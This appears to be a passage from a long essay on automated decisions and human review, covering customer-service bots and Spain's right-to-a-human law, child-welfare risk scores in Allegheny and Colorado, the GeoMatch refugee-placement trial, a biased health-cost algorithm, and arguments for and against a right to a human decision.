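The bank's phone line also shows why companies automate customer service. From May to July 2020, callers waited nearly two hours on average to report an unauthorised payment. The division taking these reports closed at night and on Sundays, and Californians could not report online. An online form available at any hour would have helped these customers more than a rule that only an employee may take a report.

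Some customers may also find it easier to type that they cannot pay than to tell a stranger. When Origin redesigned its process, it promised to set up plans only after a detailed conversation with the customer, unless the customer uses a website to choose an instalment and confirm that they can afford it. If Denise enters A$55 there, Origin learns what she can pay, which it never asked under the old routine, even though no employee has dealt with her case.

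Evidence on whether people prefer automated systems or humans is mixed. In Jabarian and Henkel's 2025 experiment, most job applicants given a choice picked the AI interviewer, though describing work experience is less embarrassing than admitting to debt. CBS News' *New bill aims to protect American call center jobs and consumers* reports that roughly 70% of Americans find automated phone systems frustrating compared with human agents. Both findings support letting the customer choose.

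The savings from automation depend on the case. Origin's three routines ran about 123,000 times in under four years. If an employee had spent half an hour on each run, the work would have taken about ten full-time employees, a small expense for a company of Origin's size, even if unanswered calls doubled it. Bank of America's filter rejected about 188,000 reports in little more than eight months. At an hour each, checking them would have taken around 140 people, whom the bank would have had to find during a pandemic. Cost is therefore a much better excuse for the bank's filter than for Origin's routines, but it does not excuse sending people to an agency that hardly ever answered the phone.

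### Rules on reaching a person

Spain now gives customers a right to speak to a human. Law 10/2025, published in the official gazette (BOE, 2025), covers essential services such as energy, water and transport, and large companies in other sectors. Banks and telecoms companies must first follow the rules for their own sectors.

- A company may not use answering machines or similar tools as its only form of customer service.
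- A customer can ask for a person at any point in a conversation with a bot, and the company must meet 95% of these requests within three minutes on average.
- A customer who is unhappy with the employee's help can ask for a supervisor.
- A company generally may not cut off a continuing service while it considers a complaint about the reason for the cut-off.
- Customer service must be accessible to vulnerable people, especially those who are disabled or aged 65 or over, whatever their digital skills.

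The company must also prove that it has complied, so a customer does not have to show that nobody answered. The law took effect on 28 December 2025. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) says companies have 12 months to adapt, until 28 December 2026, although the law's preamble mentions only six months.

These protections would help Ines, who could explain to an employee why the name on the account differs from hers. But the law defines personal attention as a real-time answer from a human operator who identifies themselves. The operator doesn't need any power over the outcome, so an employee like the one who admitted the chatbot's error to Moffatt would qualify.

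US Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. It would make companies tell callers at the outset if they are talking to an AI bot, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Customers could also demand an immediate transfer to a human agent in the United States, according to congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. The bill had not moved beyond a Senate committee by June 2026, as wtfvote.us' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* shows.

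The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, began considering call-centre rules on 26 March 2026 (FCC, 2026). It is seeking comment on letting customers transfer to a representative based in the United States, but the proposal targets foreign call centres and has not become a rule. Both initiatives are partly about American jobs. For someone with a frozen card, an agent's ability to unfreeze it matters more than where the agent works.

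A right to ask for a person also does little for people who never get in touch, and two of Origin's routines acted when a customer had not replied. The Federal Court responded by requiring human checks for three years. Before Origin disconnected a customer in hardship, its staff had to confirm that the customer had received the payment plans the law required and that disconnection was a last resort. A compliance officer had to oversee the process and report to Origin's board every year. Such a check protects Denise even if she is too ill or ashamed to call. Companies disconnect far fewer customers than they send reminders to, so they can have a person decide each disconnection carefully even if software handles everything before it.

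## Child protection: a risk score and a caseworker who decides

In parts of the United States, software assigns a risk score to each report of child abuse or neglect, and a caseworker decides whether to investigate. If the caseworker dismisses a report about a child in danger, the child may be hurt again. Investigating a report about a child who is safe puts the family through an intrusive inquiry that can end in foster care. Researchers have measured what caseworkers do when they can depart from the score.

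### From a phone call to a default

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. Suppose a teacher phones the county's hotline because six-year-old Leo keeps coming to school hungry. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes how the county handles such a call.

1. A call screener takes down the teacher's account and identifies the people in Leo's household.
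2. The screener checks their names against the county's database, which covers earlier child-welfare reports, public benefits, criminal justice and mental-health care.
3. The tool uses these records to estimate how likely a judge is to order Leo's removal from his home within two years, and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20.
4. The screener considers the score alongside the teacher's account and the records, and decides whether Leo's family needs an investigation.

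The tool matters only where the county can choose whether to investigate. The law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, whatever the score. But about four in five reports in 2017 were of a kind the county may dismiss, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

At first, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report if the tool scored the risk of removal at 18 or more. By 2024, the software filled in a default for scores at both ends of the scale.

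| Score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate |
| 1–12 | All aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol" | Do not investigate |
| Any other case | | The score | None |

A supervisor can override either default. If Leo scores 19, an investigator will visit unless a supervisor steps in, so the score determines the decision by default. If he scores 15, the score only informs the decision. The investigator never sees the score.

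### What screeners did when the score was wrong

After the launch, a fault made the tool read some records as zero and show the wrong score for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

Screeners were more likely to reject a flag when it was wrong, but they still investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had mistakenly flagged as mandatory to investigate, compared with 66% of the reports it flagged as mandatory. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, since a child who should have scored 17 is also at high risk.

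Screeners' judgement protected children from scores that were too low better than it protected families from scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had good reason to worry. Scores that were too high showed no such clear pattern, except at the top of the scale.

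It would be unethical to give staff false scores about real children on purpose, so the fault offered a rare test. But the fault did not affect cases at random, and the study cannot show what a screener would have done with the right score for the same family. It also uses the corrected score as the standard, although that score is only a prediction too. A screener who investigated Leo despite a low score may never have suspected a fault. She may have acted because she read about three earlier reports that the tool had counted as zero, or because the teacher's account alarmed her.

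The study does show that review in Allegheny was more than nominal. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that between December 2016 and November 2018, staff followed the default in only 61% of the cases the tool marked for automatic investigation.

### Screeners and the racial gap

When staff can depart from a score, prejudice can also influence their decisions. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined whether this happened in Allegheny County. The county then sent the researchers corrected data, which they used in an *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). These are the corrected figures for reports on which staff had a choice.

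| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The county never let the tool decide alone. If it had investigated every child the tool classed as high-risk, Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to face an investigation. When screeners used the tool, the figure was 16%. The hypothetical rule would also have meant more investigations overall, but that does not explain the wider gap.

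Screeners therefore prevented much of the disparity the tool would have produced by itself. But the gap was almost as small before screeners started using the tool, so these figures do not show that adding it made decisions more equal. They also do not show how much of any gap was unfair, because the children's circumstances may have differed.

Screeners may have narrowed the gap by giving less weight to old records. One said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today", according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If Leo's father went to prison before Leo was born, a screener can ask whether that helps explain why Leo is hungry.

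In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than screeners using it, but with corrected data it was 2 points less accurate. The researchers concluded that they could not say which was better. Accuracy is hard to measure because it is judged by whether a court later removed the child, and an investigation makes removal more likely.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the tool reduced racial disparities. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, an earlier version of their study found that the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. That gap can fall while the overall gap stays nearly constant, because Black children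 receive high scores more often. Screeners who treat children with the same score alike will therefore still investigate a larger share of Black children.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

None of these studies shows whether children were safer. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested this with a similar tool in a Colorado county, in a trial of 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. The newest version of the paper, from February 2026, corrects errors in earlier drafts.

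Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. After hearing the caller's account, one member opened the tool. If the researchers had randomly assigned the family to the tool, the screen showed each child's score and highlighted the highest. Otherwise, it showed no score. Alongside the scores, the screen showed the chance of removal at each score, from less than 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at 20, but not why a child had a particular score. The tool used only past records, nearly all of which the workers could look up themselves, and did not use the new allegation.

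Workers did not have to consult or follow the tool, but they wrote down its scores in at least 73% of the cases where they could see them. The researchers then tracked the children through hospital records.

| Outcome per 1,000 children | Without the tool | With the tool | Chance of a difference this large if the tool had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions with an injury | 166 | 132 | 7% |
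| Admissions with confirmed maltreatment | 12 | 10 | 59% |
| Children with the most extreme pattern of hospital visits | 15 | 6 | 0.4% |

The 21% fall in injury admissions is large but narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The result for the most extreme cases is stronger, but the researchers had not planned that test in advance. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also improved (p = 0.046), and all six moved in the right direction. Together these results make it likely that the tool helped, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

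The evidence on disparities is weaker. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by roughly half or more, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result, but it came from an error in how the statistical software handled the data. Workers without the tool investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. This gap largely disappeared with the tool, but the trial included only 170 Black children.

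### Better decisions without following the score

The workers did not achieve these gains by following the score. Teams with the tool chose different children to investigate, but they investigated no more children in total and no more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children these teams sent them to see, compared with 6% for teams without the tool. The children whom teams with the tool decided not to investigate later had somewhat fewer of the worrying hospital visits.

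The teams' notes may help explain how this happened. When the score was available, workers wrote more often about siblings and custody. For children with a longer history, they also wrote more often about what was new and what was past. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. If Leo scored 16, for instance, a team might notice that the earlier reports all concerned a stepfather who had since moved out.

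Almost all of the benefit was in complex cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty. The researchers could not rule out that seeing a number on the screen, whatever its value, simply reminded workers to think about family history.

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because the law requires investigating some low-scoring children and rules out investigating some high-scoring ones. In a simulation that favoured the tool, workers with the score did slightly better than the tool alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. Using the tool alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than workers' decisions did.

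A second randomised trial suggests that acting on a high score can also help, which differs from the pattern in Colorado. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 reports in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-scoring children in foster care and gave more of them services. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Some of the fall may be because children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom people would report.

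### Objections to the scores

One objection is that the records mostly describe people who use public services. Suppose Leo's mother, Dana, received treatment for depression at a public clinic, while her richer neighbour paid a private therapist for the same illness. The county may have a record only of Dana's treatment, so two equally capable mothers could get different scores. The tool also uses a child's removal from home as a proxy for harm. If officials used to take children from poor families too readily, a tool trained on their decisions will treat poor children as being in greater danger.

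*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes researchers' argument that tools such as Allegheny's embed excessive surveillance of families in this way. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners investigated reports with very high scores about equally often in poor and rich neighbourhoods, so they saw no sign that screeners made the problem worse. But this does not show whether families in poor neighbourhoods deserved their high scores.

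Disabled parents may face the same problem. *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, a website that collects coverage of the county, lists Associated Press reports on how the tool may flag parents with disabilities and on scrutiny by the Justice Department. The Colorado tool left out disability, race and ethnicity, but records of the services a parent used because of a disability may still affect the score. A diagnosis is also weak evidence of how Dana looks after Leo. A worker can find out whether she copes well with some help, while the score can reflect only what is in the records.

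Dana also has no practical way to contest the score. The investigator who visits her has not seen it and cannot explain it. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found through interviews that even the screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighed them. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to work out how it behaved. If somebody else's record has raised Dana's score, she will not know there is anything to correct.

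### The agencies' replies, and the spread of the tools

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replies that the score affects only the decision to investigate. Dana can still give her side to an investigator whom the score has not influenced. This gives her real protection against losing Leo, but none against a needless investigation. The county has a good reason not to warn parents before a visit, since an abusive parent could hide the evidence, but that does not prevent it from explaining the score afterwards.

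The county also argues that the alternatives are worse. Many states use checklists that workers fill in by hand, which can be subjective and full of mistakes. In a Californian comparison, 75% of the children whom a predictive model placed in the top risk group later entered foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group chosen by a checklist. A model built to predict foster care would be expected to do better on that measure, but it also did better on confirmed abuse, by 33% to 13%. An ethical review that the county describes on its page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* approved of the tool largely because it was more accurate than earlier methods.

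These replies did not satisfy the people affected. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held discussions with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, whose views of such tools were mostly negative. The county wrote that their concerns "did not appear justified", and pointed to the evidence on racial gaps. But that evidence does not address some participants' views that families should have a say in how the tools are used, and that the money spent on them would do more good if families received it.

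Allegheny County still uses its tool, and federal policy now favours tools of this kind. On 5 March 2026 the Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) promoted them as a way to make decisions more accurate and consistent. The agency then offered US$6 million for pilots (Route Fifty, *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare*, 2026) and has funded 10 jurisdictions (Administration for Children and Families, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*).

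### Why caseworkers' judgement helped

These caseworkers did better than studies of automation bias might suggest, probably in part because they knew things the score left out. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions were looking at the same image the AI had supposedly read. But the Colorado workers had heard the new allegation, which the tool did not use, and Allegheny's screeners could open the original records when the tool misread them.

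Training probably helped too. Before the trial, the Colorado workers went through examples where the score should not settle the matter, such as a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse. They also had time to talk. About a quarter of their discussions lasted 15 minutes or more, whereas Judith, the hotel manager, had 20 minutes for 40 names.

Finally, the workers were allowed to disagree with the tool. In Colorado they faced no professional penalty for ignoring it, and Allegheny's supervisors regularly overrode the defaults. Australia's aged-care assessors may know just as much about the people they meet, but they cannot act on that knowledge. Some Allegheny screeners, however, told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it, so they were less free in practice than the rules suggest.

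Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most or whether an agency could do without one. Experience may be the hardest to preserve. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced screeners stayed closer to the score than senior colleagues who had screened reports before the tool existed. Allegheny's tool is now ten years old, and a screener hired today has never had to judge a report like the one about Leo without it.

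## Whether a human decision is still owed when the algorithm is more accurate

Colorado's caseworkers made good use of their freedom to depart from a score, but in many other jobs people who depart from a formula make the decision worse. This is the most damaging objection to a rule that a human must decide. If software would make fewer mistakes about who needs care or qualifies for a benefit, some of the people the rule is meant to protect will go without help they should have had. If a man loses his disability benefit because a clerk misread his file, having a human decide has not helped him.

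### Formulas compared with experts

Someone who has to predict how a patient will fare can weigh the facts in their head, perhaps after talking to colleagues, or put them into an equation. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) looked at 136 studies that compared the two methods and found the equation "almost invariably equal to or superior to" human judgement.

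Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour to compare the accuracy of formulas with that of human judgement. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. They were substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half they were only slightly better, equally accurate or worse. Equal accuracy is still a problem for the argument against outsourcing, because a formula usually costs less and is faster, and both benefit people waiting for care.

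According to Kuncel (2013), earlier reviews suggest that the pattern arises because people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it into a decision. This supports having an assessor ask the questions and a formula weigh the answers, as in Australian aged care. It does not support the ban on overrides, because a formula cannot weigh a fact that the form leaves out.

In all these comparisons, a prediction counts as correct if it matches what was later recorded. They do not test whether anyone chose the right thing to predict, or whether people's lives go better when an organisation acts on the predictions.

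### Choosing where refugees live

A trial in Switzerland tested whether refugees' lives go better when software called GeoMatch recommends which canton they should live in. The government sends each refugee or refugee family to one of 26 cantons, and few of them move to another within three years.

1. It learns from the records of earlier arrivals how much time people of a given age, sex, nationality, language and family situation spent in work in each canton.
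2. It predicts how much of the next three years the adults in a new case would spend in work in each canton.
3. It recommends a canton with the aim of making total employment across all refugees as high as possible, while respecting each canton's quota.
4. A placement officer accepts the recommendation or chooses another canton.

Maximising the total can be bad for an individual. Suppose two refugees, Samir and Yara, arrive when two cantons have one place each.

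| | Chance of work in canton A | Chance of work in canton B |
|---|---|---|
| Samir | 45% | 40% |
| Yara | 50% | 30% |

Sending Samir to A and Yara to B would produce 0.75 jobs on average, and swapping them would produce 0.9. The software therefore sends Samir to B, the worse canton for him, even if every prediction about him is right.

Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018), in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, first tested the assignment method on past records from the United States and Switzerland. Migration Data Portal's *GeoMatch* reports estimated employment gains of roughly 40–70%. Nobody had acted on the recommendations, so the researchers had to estimate their effect, and they did so with the same model that had chosen the placements.

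Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, explain why it is risky to evaluate placements with the same model that chose them. Suppose Samir has a 30% chance of work in every canton, but model errors produce estimates from 25% to 35%. The software picks the canton with the 35% estimate, and the evaluation then shows a five-point gain that does not exist. On simulated data in which no placement method could do better than chance, the 2018 procedure produced estimated gains of around 60%. Of the 55 papers the researchers found in a leading management journal, 53 evaluated their methods this way.

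GeoMatch's developers replied in Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They re-estimated the American gains with methods that use data on refugees who happened to have gone where the algorithm would have sent them. The gains were of similar size, and statistically significant in most analyses but not all. These results make it less likely that the American gains were illusory, but several of the estimates were too imprecise to rule that out.

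The Swiss trial is better evidence because the government acted on the recommendations. In *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) report results for 2,000 cases placed between January 2020 and June 2023. For each case, the officer saw either GeoMatch's recommendation or a canton drawn at random from the available places, without knowing which.

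| Outcome | Random recommendation | Gain with GeoMatch, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in work over three years | 22.3% | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.3 |
| The same, for people placed in 2022–2023 | 22.3% | 3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| At least one adult in work after three years | 47.7% | 5.2 | 1.1 to 9.2 |

The main result is only just distinguishable from zero, and the researchers built the tool themselves and had not planned the separate analysis of later arrivals. But they registered their main analysis before receiving the employment data, which come from official records. The backtest on Swiss records had suggested that the share of refugees in work would rise by 11 percentage points, but in the trial's closest comparison it rose by only 4.6. Stricter quotas and the pandemic may explain much of the shortfall. The gain is still valuable, since the researchers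 assume a running cost of only 50 Swiss francs per adult.

However, Swiss officers normally place these refugees from files, under quotas, without meeting them. The random recommendations imitated that practice, so GeoMatch did not have to beat anyone's considered judgement. American placements also seem to have been little better than chance. In *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*, Bansak and Paulson (2020) calculated that past placements there achieved 69% of the best possible employment score, compared with 67% for random ones. The accuracy objection is very strong in such cases, because nobody was exercising the judgement that a rule requiring a human decision would protect.

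The Swiss officers followed 96.5% of GeoMatch's recommendations and 97.3% of the random ones, so they apparently had little idea where anyone would find work. Bansak and colleagues conclude that predictive tools can improve decisions when they "support, rather than replace" people, but an officer handled every case, so the trial did not test replacement. On these figures, removing the officers would probably have changed employment very little. It might have mattered for the few refugees whose placement an officer changed, but the averages don't show how those refugees fared.

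### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The Swiss authority wanted refugees to find work, and GeoMatch predicted whether they would. But an algorithm can also accurately predict something its users should not have asked it to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in software that American health systems used to find patients with complex illnesses who needed extra help.

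1. The health systems wanted to rank patients by how much care they needed, which no database records directly.
2. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care and used that as a proxy for need.
3. Black patients had less access to care, so the system spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill.
4. The software therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients.
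5. The extra help went to patients with high scores, so many Black patients who needed it missed out.

Suppose Grace and Helen both have diabetes, heart failure and bad kidneys. Helen sees a specialist every month, and her care costs $12,000 a year. Grace cannot get time off work for appointments, and her care costs $7,000. If a programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, software that predicts both costs exactly will accept Helen and reject Grace. A more accurate forecast would not help Grace, because her costs really are lower.

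Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. It reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

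This case undermines the accuracy objection, but it doesn't show that doctors should have chosen the patients. The remedy was to give the software a better target, and it continued to do the ranking. A doctor who met Grace might have seen how ill she was, but doctors across the country could also have favoured patients who turned up every month. Nobody would then have had a single set of scores in which to find the pattern.

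### What a prediction leaves undecided

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan think such problems are built into all systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), they argue that accuracy does not make these decisions legitimate. Among other flaws, the systems often predict something other than what matters, and they give people little chance to contest the result. It may also be unclear what to do even when the prediction is good.

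*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of two students who are equally likely to drop out of college, one because she is struggling and the other because he plans to found a company. Counselling would help the first far more than the second. A college that offers counselling to the students with the highest risk scores will waste some of it, however accurate the scores are. It needs to know who would benefit, and finding out usually requires an experiment.

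Somebody also has to decide how high a risk must be before an organisation acts on it. Narayanan cites a bail simulation in which risk predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Those gains are impressive, but they don't establish how dangerous a person must be before a court may jail them. To study that threshold, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between becoming the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents considered jail so harmful that, in Stevenson and Mayson's view, no existing tool could identify anyone dangerous enough to detain. Critics can dispute whether a survey is a good way to measure the value of liberty, but better forecasts would not resolve that dispute.

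Narayanan calls it a category error to ask whether an algorithm is fair, because people experience the whole process around it. When Kentucky's courts introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within each county, judges changed their treatment of both groups to a similar degree. But judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed cities did, a difference that testing the software alone would not have revealed.

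A slightly more accurate model may be a worse choice if its decisions are much harder to explain and review. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting welfare fraud used flawed data to accuse people and gave them no chance to appeal, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. An agency with the same error rate and a good appeal process would have done much less harm. Narayanan says that developers resist such protections because the protections require staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive.

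He doesn't conclude that a person must make every decision. He imagines software that explains its decisions, corrects wrong data when someone supplies a document, and passes unfamiliar cases to a human. In 2025 he thought such systems were well out of reach, and said that predictive tools should support human decisions in the meantime.

### Counting the mistakes that remain

A less accurate method can leave fewer people with the wrong result if appeals correct a larger share of its mistakes. In an invented example, an agency decides 1,000 applications for home care. Its staff would get 150 wrong, and appeals would correct 40% of those, leaving 90. Software would get only 100 wrong, but appeals would correct 5% of those, leaving 95.

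The difference is small and depends heavily on the appeals. If staff would leave 90 mistakes, the software compares with them as follows.

| Software mistakes that appeals correct | Mistakes that remain | Which method leaves fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | Staff |
| 5% | 95 | Staff |
| 10% | 90 | Neither |
| 20% | 80 | Software |
| 40% | 60 | Software |

The ranking reverses if appeals correct more than a tenth of the software's mistakes, or if they correct fewer than about 37% of the staff's.

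There are reasons to expect fewer corrections when software decides. Houston's teachers could not find the mistakes in their scores, and an Australian reviewer who must apply the same formula as the assessor will repeat the formula's misjudgements. But an agency can publish the formula, let reviewers depart from it, and have them reassess the applicant's circumstances. If appeals then worked as well for the software as for staff, only 60 people would end up with the wrong result. On these figures, the agency should let the software decide first and spend the savings on appeals. That fits the modest version of the argument against outsourcing and counts against the strict one.

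The totals also leave out the harm done by mistakes that are later corrected. Frances Walter, for instance, had spent her life savings by the time she won her case against her insurer. Under the original figures, 60 people successfully appeal a wrong decision by staff, compared with five who successfully appeal one by the software. If a corrected mistake does half as much harm as a permanent one, the staff's mistakes do as much harm as 120 permanent ones, and the software's as much as 97.5. The software does less harm overall if a corrected mistake does more than one-eleventh of the harm of a permanent one. Anyone who defends human decisions because their mistakes are easier to correct must therefore also insist on fast appeals.

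A lower total number of errors can hide a serious wrong to a minority. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants have unusual circumstances that the form does not capture. Staff get 15% of cases wrong in both groups, while the software is very accurate on ordinary cases but performs poorly on unusual ones.

| | Mistakes by staff | Mistakes by software |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary applicants | 135 | 40 |
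| 100 unusual applicants | 15 | 60 |
| All 1,000 | 150 | 100 |

Replacing staff with software would mean 95 fewer mistakes for ordinary applicants but 45 more for unusual ones. The agency cannot justify the extra mistakes to unusual applicants by saying that the average applicant gains. The tax office and the job centre may also misjudge these people if both use similar software. Creel and Hellman warned of the same problem in hiring.

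If the agency can recognise the unusual cases in advance, it can send those 100 to staff and the other 900 to the software. That would produce 55 mistakes in total, fewer than either would make handling every case, and the agency would not have to choose between the groups. If it cannot recognise them, it has to decide whether the 95 gains outweigh the 45 losses, and it cannot settle that by measuring accuracy.

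### Reasons that would survive a perfect prediction

If the software never made a wrong prediction, Tom, the hotel porter, could still complain that nobody heard him before he lost his job. But a hearing that cannot change the result is a sham, and if the software is always right, it seems no hearing should change the result.

This difficulty depends on what the software is right about. It could be right every time about how many days Tom will miss next year, but it could not be right in the same way about whether the hotel should keep him after an injury at work, because the standards for that decision are fuzzy in Moor's sense. Tom can argue that the chain owes him loyalty because he was injured working for it, and a manager can judge whether that is persuasive. The claim to a hearing is therefore strongest where accuracy has no clear meaning, and weak where the case depends on a fact that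 anyone can check, such as whether a payment arrived on Tuesday.

Another complaint is that an automated assessment can be degrading in itself. Narayanan discusses hiring tools that score applicants on recorded video answers or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Journalists who tested one video tool got much higher scores for the same recording after digitally adding a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. He thinks that even without racial or sexual bias, the main harm is that people must perform for a machine and guess what will raise their scores. Employers mostly use these tools on shop and call-centre workers, and rarely on the psychologists and engineers who build them. An employer that interviews its engineers in person but has its cashiers play a balloon game treats the cashiers' time and dignity as less important than the engineers'.

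But most applicants in the Philippine experiment who could choose picked the AI interviewer, which asked about the job. The insult may come more from being judged on something irrelevant than from being questioned by a machine, since a human interviewer who scored people on their bookshelves would be just as insulting.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. An assessor who decides how much help Ruth gets with showering may one day need that help herself, and she can imagine going without it. No improvement in software could answer this argument, because software will never grow old and need help. On this view, Ruth is entitled to a decision from someone who shares her vulnerability, even if the software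 would have chosen the same level of help.

The argument that decisions should be made by someone who could change places with the person affected reflects a common feeling about machines and judgement, but it proves less than it seems to, because officials are often safe from the decisions they make. The ministers who approved Robodebt were unlikely to receive a debt notice, and being human did not stop them from approving it. The argument would support giving decisions to people who could change places with those affected, but few agencies do this. It could also apply to whoever writes an algorithm's rules. A panel of older people that set the weights in the aged-care formula would have more at stake in the result than a healthy 30-year-old assessor.

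Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right to a human decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) considers whether such a right could rest on accuracy, on people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, on the need for individual treatment, or on harm to others. He finds that none of these justifies it in general. He prefers a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 of every 100 people with a score of 30% go on to have the outcome. Huq uses the phrase more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality.

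Huq seems correct to reject a general right to a human decision, since nobody needs an official to work out a late fee. But calibration alone would not have helped Grace, because a score can match costs perfectly and still overlook her illness. Huq could answer that equality requires a better target. A court would then have to ask what a health system ought to predict, and patients deserve a hearing on that sort of question. His proposal therefore still needs human judgement in choosing what to predict, which is an earlier stage than most defenders of the right have in mind.

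In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that critics of algorithms apply a double standard. The critics demand more openness from software than any human could offer, since people's reasoning is often hidden even from themselves. Zerilli and colleagues would ask software to explain a decision as people do, by giving reasons for it, rather than by describing its inner workings.

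The charge of a double standard is fair against anyone who compares real software with an ideal official. If Judith could dismiss Tom on a hunch, it is inconsistent to object to the score only because nobody can fully explain it. But a stricter standard for software is sometimes justified because one fault can affect every case it handles, just as a city's water supply needs more testing than a private well. Requiring managers to give reasons and hear replies would also remove the double standard.

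### What the people affected would choose

Studies of people's preferences don't clearly support either side. For *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee had people read about decisions made by either a manager or an algorithm. They thought the two were about equally fair at assigning tasks and scheduling shifts, which seemed mechanical, but that the algorithm was less fair at hiring and evaluating staff, which seemed to need human skills.

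In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people thought a case was fairer with a human judge than with an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and its decisions were easier to interpret. The gap seemed to come more from a belief that human judges are accurate and thorough than from doubts about whether an AI judge would let people speak.

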